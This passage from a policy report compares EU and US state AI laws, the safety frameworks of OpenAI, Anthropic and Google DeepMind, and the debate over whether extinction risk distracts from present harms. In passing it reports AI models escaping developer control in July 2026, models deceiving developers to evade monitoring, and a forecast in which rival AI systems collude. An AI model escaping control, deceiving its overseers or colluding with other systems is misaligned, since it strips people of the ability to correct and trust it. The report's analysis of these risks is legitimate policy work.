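One product can fall under both parts of the Act. If a company builds a hiring tool on a leading language model, the tool is high-risk because of its purpose, and the model may carry systemic risk because of its capabilities. The model's developer must give the company technical information about the model. Without this information, the company could not easily check the model for bias.

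The Act also bans some practices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus added to the list, and the new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. This harm is short-term, but the EU chose to prevent it rather than respond afterwards, which makes sense because it is so hard to reverse.

### Catastrophe in California and New York

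American states have mostly written separate laws for the two kinds of risk. California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definitions.

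The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

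Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for those capabilities and what they do about them. They must also report on each new model and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

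In New York, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California generally allows 15 days, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Developers must report some incidents that fall below the fifty-person threshold, such as a loss of control that injures one person, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

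These laws are preventive, but legislators left developers to decide most of what prevention involves. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires a developer to define its own thresholds and lets the attorney general sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but it sets no level of risk at which the developer must stop. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

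AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive for a first step, and starting this way avoids writing a bad test into law. But disclosure works best when people can react to what they learn. A developer could obey the law by publishing an inadequate plan for a model that could escape permanently, and still cause a disaster that nobody could correct.

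New York's penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company in the top category, $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

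New York opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

California may go beyond disclosure. In September, after the escapes of AI models, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those standards are not yet in force.

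### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the leading American attempt to prevent discrimination by AI. It would have required companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of systems that made important decisions about people. Businesses objected to the burden, and legislators delayed the start to 30 June 2026. In April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state replaced the act before any of its duties took effect.

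The new law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. As the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains, organisations must tell people when they use AI in such a decision. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the AI played. The person can then correct wrong personal data and ask a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

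Colorado therefore moved from preventing a harm that looks correctable to correcting it afterwards. But a person reviewing one rejected application cannot see a statistical bias like the one Gao and colleagues measured. The repealed act's impact assessments would have given companies a reason to test for such bias across many applications.

Under the new law, rejected applicants will at least learn that an AI system took part, which they may not have been told before. Existing discrimination law still applies. The new law also settles how courts should divide fault between the company that made a tool and the company that used it, which has been disputed in the Workday case.

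The attorney general's office plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber objects that this promise does not bind the office, and it wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the date companies must start complying.

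California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are narrower in one respect. They apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement, whereas Colorado's law can apply when a system merely assists it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter studies an AI ranking, considers other information and has the authority to reject the ranking, the tool may fall outside California's rules but within Colorado's.

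### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress.

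The Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws have mostly targeted laws on present harms. A federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

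In September, the judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law, and xAI appealed. The judge's main reasons were that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision therefore leaves largely open whether such bans violate the right to free speech.

The laws on catastrophic risk face a different threat, which is that Congress could override them. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be among them. Colorado's law is less likely to be overridden because it covers the use of AI in decisions. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and no federal statute had displaced any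 of these state laws by early December 2026.

### How developers choose which dangers to track

The frameworks these laws require began as voluntary policies. Each developer picks a few dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and links each capability threshold to particular safeguards. A danger the developer leaves out of its framework gets no threshold and, under SB 53, usually no public report.

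OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is unusually explicit about this choice. In the April 2025 version, a capability becomes a "tracked category" if the danger it creates meets five criteria:

- It is *plausible*: OpenAI can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- It is *measurable*: a test of the capability can indicate how close the danger is.
- It is *severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
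- It is *net new*: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- It is *instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

Three capabilities qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defined a "high" level, at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "critical" level, at which it could create unprecedented ones. A model at the high level needs safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development because it could be dangerous even before release.

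The last criterion comes close to the distinction between harms that people can and cannot correct. Biased hiring fails it because companies can change their tools and compensate applicants. It also fails the fourth, because employers discriminated long before AI. Neither reason depends on how soon the harm arrives. The criteria work less well for harms that are severe but hard to measure. Gradual disempowerment could be irremediable, but it would not qualify because no existing test of a single model would show how close it was. A developer using these criteria would need another way to monitor such harms.

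The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires the company to report regularly on the risks from its models. The August report that METR reviewed was one of these reports.

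Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic could not have kept rivals from training similar models. But a commitment to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and one that ends when competitors press ahead gives the public little protection in a race. The change also shows the limits of laws that rely on companies' own frameworks. SB 53 was already in force, and it allowed Anthropic to drop the commitment as long as the company published and explained the change.

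The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. If a model reaches one, the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model, and in some cases before using it widely inside the company. Google warns that its precautions will be less effective if other developers do not adopt similar ones. OpenAI reserves the right to relax some of its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. All three companies therefore make their strictest precautions depend to some extent on what their rivals do.

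### The case of manipulation

There is little agreement about where to draw the line between short-term and long-term risks, as manipulation shows. An AI model could persuade one lonely user to spend money, which is an ordinary consumer harm, or help a government deceive millions of voters, and both might require much the same technical ability.

| Rule or policy | Treatment of manipulation | Main response |
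|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Prohibition since February 2025 |
| EU code of practice | One of the four named systemic risks | Testing and safeguards for the model |
| Google DeepMind | Capability threshold since September 2025 | Review when a model reaches the threshold |
| OpenAI | Tracked from 2023, removed in April 2025 | Usage rules and investigations of misuse |
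| Anthropic | No formal threshold | Usage rules |
| California and New York | Not a catastrophic risk in itself | None specific to manipulation |

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, listed persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The 2025 version moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI now relies on its general rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and efforts to find and stop influence operations. Most of these measures detect and correct abuse while people are using the product. Five months after that change, Google made the opposite choice and added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

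Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments. Researchers have since measured parts of it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in political conversations with almost 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make models less accurate. The experiment measured changes in opinion after a conversation, so it does not show how many votes a real campaign would change.

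Whether people can correct the harm also depends on when they discover it. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after reports of a covert online campaign, and the country held a new election the following May. This drastic remedy was possible because the court acted before a new president took office. If the manipulation had been discovered years later, nobody could have undone the winner's decisions.

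Using both approaches therefore seems reasonable. OpenAI's can deal with scams and minor influence campaigns, where investigators will see many cases and learn from them. Google's is better suited to a model that could manipulate officials or whole electorates before anyone noticed. OpenAI cannot entirely avoid Google's approach, because it signed the European code and so has to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

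### One process for both kinds

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, describes a process that any organisation can apply to any AI risk. The process has four functions: *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*. The framework does not sort systems into legal classes or set capability thresholds.

For a hiring tool, an employer would decide who is responsible for it (govern), work out which applicants it could harm and how (map), test it with paired applications (measure), and then change, restrict or withdraw it (manage). A company testing an AI agent's hacking skills would follow the same steps by giving somebody the authority to stop the test, listing the outside systems the agent might reach, checking whether the isolation holds and the monitoring works, and fixing any gaps before starting. If OpenAI had done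 the last two steps properly in July 2026, it might have prevented the escape or at least noticed it sooner.

NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to bias, invented facts and environmental damage. The framework it supplements has the same stopping rule for short-term and long-term harm. Development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk, until people can manage the danger well enough.

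The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Two companies could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Colorado's 2024 act would have given the framework some legal force by letting companies cite their use of it as part of a defence, but that provision disappeared with the rest of the act. In 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, which would narrow the present harms it covers.

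### What falls between the categories

The biggest gap in the American laws is harm that builds up across many events. If a model contributed to ten separate accidents that each killed ten people, the 100 deaths would not meet California's or New York's definition of a catastrophe, because no single incident killed more than 50. The suicides in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI don't meet the definition for the same reason. Colorado's law on automated decisions doesn't cover them either, since a conversation with a chatbot is not a decision about a job or a loan. Some states have filled part of this gap with chatbot laws, and Colorado is writing the rules for its own.

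New York's law counts damage to property but expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares. An AI-driven market crash could therefore erase far more than $1 billion of people's savings without counting as a catastrophe.

Another gap concerns general-purpose models that employers use for hiring. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must tell an employer about a tool's limitations only if somebody marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the tool for such decisions. An employer that pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot has to notify the applicants, but may receive no such information from the chatbot's maker. The models that Gao and colleagues tested were general-purpose.

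California's legislators found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, so a model below the 10²⁶ threshold could do what once required a model above it.

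Small failures that warn of larger ones fit these categories least well. Because OpenAI's models injured nobody when they escaped in July, the loss of control itself would not be reportable under the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The escape would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Each of those conditions could be disputed. The European code more broadly requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days.

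Other developers may learn little even from incidents that qualify for reporting, because New York will exempt the reports from its freedom-of-information law. The state will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2028.

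## Does work on one kind of risk help or hurt work on the other?

California has adopted rules on automated hiring decisions and on catastrophic risk from AI, so one government can work on both. But legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, and many critics think that talk of human extinction takes up too much of each. The claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to the harm AI does now is called the *distraction hypothesis*.

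### The case that extinction is a distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial published the next month, is the best-known objection. It argues that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings technology firms more investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that the idea also allows a small group of executives and technologists to dominate the discussion, while other communities have little say. In Scientific American the same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, argued that corporate laboratories use pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators'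 attention towards imaginary scenarios.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published in September 2025, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make a stronger version of the argument. They grant that work on present harms and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops once people assign an overwhelming expected value to preventing extinction, because then no present harm can ever come first. They also suspect that companies like the subject of extinction because it costs them nothing. A company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if AI kills everyone, whereas a rule about discrimination or water use could cost the company money this year.

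Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds a milder view. In a November 2026 interview reported in *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), he said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that the subject was "stealing all the attention" from jobs, schools and health care. He wants policies now that encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

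In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that people would be more concerned about present harms if there were less talk about extinction. This could be true even if concern about present harms hasn't fallen. Suppose that public discussion of AI risk triples while discussion of bias rises by half. Bias then makes up half its former share of the discussion, although people talk about it more than before. Whether the added discussion of other risks displaced discussion of bias depends on whether people would otherwise have talked about bias or about something unrelated to AI.

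The answer could differ for public concern, research funding and lawmaking. Companies' motives are a separate question, because a company can benefit from a true warning.

### Three experiments on public concern

The claim about public concern has been tested most directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

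In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms from AI, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the group that read about existential risk differed from the control group.

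| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause existential harm. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two. The exception was in May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower.

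Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, testing that many at the usual 5 percent level would produce three or four false alarms on average. After a correction for this, only three figures in the table remained statistically significant: the two for existential harm and the 0.18 for immediate harm in February. The fall in May narrowly missed significance, with a corrected P-value of 0.051 against the conventional limit of 0.05.

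The larger experiment in June is a better reason to doubt the result than a thousandth of a point, which is too small a difference to justify dismissing it. The June experiment's published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so they are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.18 points but not with one of 0.42. However, all the June participants were American, while half of those in May were British, so the June experiment cannot rule out an effect in Britain.

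These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make most people care much less about bias or misinformation. They are consistent with the opinion polls, in which more people worry about present harms than about extinction. But they provide little evidence about budgets or legislative agendas, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten without making the trade-off a foundation faces when it divides money between projects.

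They also don't test whether coverage of one risk distracts from another by displacing it. The comparison was with people who read nothing, but in a real newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about biased hiring. Mollick is complaining about this kind of displacement. To test for it, researchers would have to study what editors publish as well as how readers respond.

### Research money and research papers

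Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, has directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. The grants are evidence that long-term risks distract from present ones only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms. Open Philanthropy grew out of an organisation that looks for the most effective charities, so the money might instead have gone to work on malaria or pandemics.

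People in the two fields disagree about which of them is short of resources. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a complaint among AI ethics researchers that work on extinction draws away funding and talented students, and note that some people on the other side dispute this. They recommend testing the question with data, but the data so far are patchy.

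The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress in AI, thinks the imbalance instead favors work on short-term risks. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* estimates that conference papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also compares the more than 400 people who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft in 2024 with an estimated 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined. The 125 is a rough guess, a quarter of a total projected in 2022.

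The ratio may also be out of date. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Dedicated safety organisations or funders backed 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 (16 percent) in 2026. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, over ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder, but most of the growth has come from researchers without such backing. Those researchers must have been working on something else before, and the count does not show whether it was present harms.

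Both fields had room to grow without taking from each other. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 1,178, about one in eight, concerned risk or reliability of any kind.

A more definite harm is that researchers in the two fields learn little from each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet some of their methods are nearly the same. In both fields, researchers have changed one feature of a situation to see whether the model's decision changes. Gao and colleagues changed only an applicant's name to detect bias in hiring, and Anthropic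 changed the evidence that a target was real to find out why its models had kept attacking.

Following the same funders and researchers over time would provide better evidence. If a foundation increased its spending on extinction risk and cut its spending on discrimination, while similar foundations did neither, that would support the distraction hypothesis. In one small but clear case of displacement, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their 2026 assessment to concentrate on the frontier of AI.

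### Lawmaking and companies' motives

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess each premise of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. In their reconstruction, this happens through four effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, companies that frame the debate around future risks, and politicians who focus on future AI. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

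Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed people about extinction. Some of the new money could also have paid for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the danger. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a company that lobbies for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they don't think it needs to talk about extinction to do so.

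There is less evidence on how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues mention that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that the company took the feature offline. A present harm can therefore embarrass a company into acting, but one example is not enough to establish what companies usually talk about. According to Bristow and colleagues, companies gain from talk of existential risk because it makes their products seem powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and may lead to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

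That last benefit depends on how legislators write the rules. California's and New York's laws, for example, mostly spare small competitors. Warning about extinction is also a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since it gives legislators a reason to regulate. And even if companies have selfish motives, the danger may be real. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, advise decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless those motives affect the warning's credibility.

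Swoboda and colleagues pointed out in January 2025 that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This evidence is out of date, because he has since signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project likewise wrote that no law on catastrophic misalignment had passed at the time, and that most state AI bills dealt with subjects such as bias, privacy and child pornography.

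Events since then give the distraction hypothesis little support. Concern about extinction had little to do with Colorado's repeal of its law against algorithmic discrimination or with the federal attack on similar laws. Congress did act on a present harm in 2025 when it passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI.

Loi and colleagues give a more specific example of influence. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access to an important office, but not that any particular bill on present harms would have passed without that access.

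The last premise is that attention to one kind of risk must be taken from the other. Price and Connelly call it absurd to think that people cannot worry about two things at once. This is true of someone reading a newspaper, but a committee that can hold only one more hearing this year may have to choose. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone concerned with present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone concerned with extinction may expect this to do nothing about a system that resists control.

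Loi and colleagues' point about expected value also holds in a limited form. A strict longtermist may indeed have to put preventing extinction before reducing any present harm. But Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, argued for spending on safety by counting mainly people alive today, and that reasoning gives weight to present harms too.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two groups look for policies both could support instead of trying to settle which risk matters more. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law called an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but not on why. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, did not share a theory of where rights come from. Stix and Maas think such agreements are suitable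 when a practical problem is urgent and the deeper dispute will not end soon.

Stix and Maas gave historical reasons for thinking that unity helps. A bitter public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over the prospects for nanotechnology created a crude picture of the field and may have weakened the field's influence on policy. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about a treaty limiting them in 1972. These examples are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate the point, and the cases also differed in other ways.

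Disinformation is one of their AI examples. Someone worried about the next election and someone worried about humanity's ability to handle a crisis in 2040 can both want the public to have reliable information. The two could also agree on norms for publishing research that others might misuse, or on limits to military AI.

Stix and Maas also warned that such an agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because it skips over the reasons behind it and nobody has worked out its limits. People may also settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which everyone can accept because it requires nothing in particular. Stix and Maas therefore advised people to agree on specific policies, such as a certificate that a product receives only after passing named tests.

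In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) go further and argue for regulating AI as a whole. They want oversight at every major stage, from design and training to deployment and later changes to the model. Legislators can amend a law against present harms to deal with a new danger instead of starting again. If the law requires the government to screen models before release, officials may also notice a model that is dangerous in other ways. Fear of catastrophe can in turn bring money and political support from people who would not have campaigned about privacy.

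Red teaming is a clear example of work that can help with both kinds of risk. People who try to make a model produce abusive text also learn how easily users can manipulate it, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and whether it reveals dangerous information. The same staff, legal powers and access to the model can therefore be used to test for both. Suppose it costs $8 million to set up a testing office with secure access, $1 million to test for bias and $3 million to test for dangerous capabilities. Two separate offices would cost $20 million, and one shared office $12 million.

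However, a broad law may be harder to pass because it gives more people something to oppose. A single law also doesn't guarantee equal progress on both kinds of risk. The EU covered both in one act, then postponed only the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring.

The table compares three measures that mostly serve both aims with two that can set them against each other.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
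|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which harms keep recurring, such as bad medical advice | Gives warning of near misses, such as an escape that injures nobody |
| Independent testing | Finds bias and unsafe answers | Finds dangerous abilities and ways around oversight |
| Audits | Check whether a company corrected known faults | Check whether monitoring and other safeguards work |
| Restricting open models | Could limit abusive image tools, but gives large companies more power | Keeps dangerous abilities from some people, at least for a time |
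| Slowing development | Leaves existing systems in use and delays benefits | Gives people more time to find and fix flaws |

Measures that address both kinds of risk still have to be designed for both. An incident office needs a reporting threshold low enough to catch both a chatbot that harms people one at a time and a minor case of an AI system escaping control. It would still need tests or audits to find biased hiring. An auditor with a month to examine a company still has to decide what to look at first.

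Some people who disagree sharply about the future of AI still agree on these measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, much as electricity did, while the AI Futures Project expects far more abrupt change. Both support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies and only 25% opponents".

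### Where the measures conflict

The other 25 percent includes access to powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) calls the tension over access "inescapable". To guard against a superintelligence, governments would want the most powerful AI to be controlled by a few organisations they can watch, but to guard against inequality and abuses of power, people would want control to be spread widely, which often means making powerful models available to more people.

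Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the main example of how work on one kind of risk can hurt work on the other. If a government banned them, criminals might find it harder to obtain a model without safeguards. But more businesses would then depend on a few companies' models, and a single flaw could expose all of those businesses at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access to models that some safety research needs.

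The AI Futures Project replies that hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects the leading companies to reach dangerous levels of capability first, and would rather regulate them or have countries agree to slow down. Limits on the largest companies could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misaligned AI. This answers part of the objection well, but open models are only months behind the leading ones, so the question of what to do about them would soon return.

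The dispute is only partly one between short-term and long-term risks. Open image models also make it easier to create sexual pictures of real people, a present harm that a ban could reduce. Laws against immediate harms might discourage open-source development, which Tokson and colleagues consider an advantage and Narayanan and Kapoor would consider a disadvantage.

Preventing misuse can also conflict with protecting privacy. A chatbot could judge more accurately whether a question about a poison was malicious if it had access to the user's search history. That access might prevent a rare attack, but it would expose the private information of millions of people who have no plans to harm anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving chatbots this access partly because a system with more data and more authority to make decisions is more dangerous if it fails.

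Slowing development has the most obvious drawback, since people who would have benefited from a new medicine or a good AI tutor have to wait. It also does nothing about hiring software that employers already use. It would help with present harms indirectly, by giving courts and regulators longer to deal with each generation of systems before the next one arrived. A pause aimed only at the most capable models would delay fewer of these benefits, because schools and hospitals could go on learning to use existing models.

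### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should rely mainly on resilience, and they sort the measures that promote it into four groups. The first strengthens society in general, for example by supporting a free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise in government, and the third provides direct defences such as early-warning systems. They think these three groups would help whatever happens with AI. The fourth, which includes open models and competition among regulators, would help if AI develops gradually but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

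The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that controls on nuclear weapons, though enormously expensive, work to some extent because bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, because its main techniques are widely known. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict more and more models and research, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat those restrictions.

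Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for strengthening defenses instead of restricting AI comes from computer security. Automated tools have long been able to find far more software flaws than any person could, and anyone could download them. Governments did not ban these tools. Defenders used them too, companies paid people who reported flaws, and software became easier to repair, although teenagers were able to bring down major websites for a time. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter control of dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

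In the Zero Energy tests, two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated network. This result makes this argument more urgent, because if open models reach the same level within months, restrictions alone will not protect anyone for long. It also makes the argument less reassuring, because many hospitals and schools cannot strengthen their defences that quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help for a short time. The benefit depends on what defenders do with that time. Suppose 6,000 hospitals need better defences and a national programme can upgrade 500 a month. If restrictions delay attackers by four months, 2,000 more hospitals will be ready. Without the programme, the delay will leave the hospitals as exposed as before. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly recommends this kind of adaptation alongside limits on AI capabilities, which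 become less practical on their own as advanced AI gets cheaper to develop.

The main reply is that resilience cannot undo an irreversible loss. AI safety researcher Krueger (2026) writes in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Krueger thinks extinction may be more likely than not and wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. The AI Futures Project adds that giving defenders their own AI will not help if that AI is misaligned too. In the worst version of its forecast, Chinese and American systems that are supposed to defend against each other make a deal instead.

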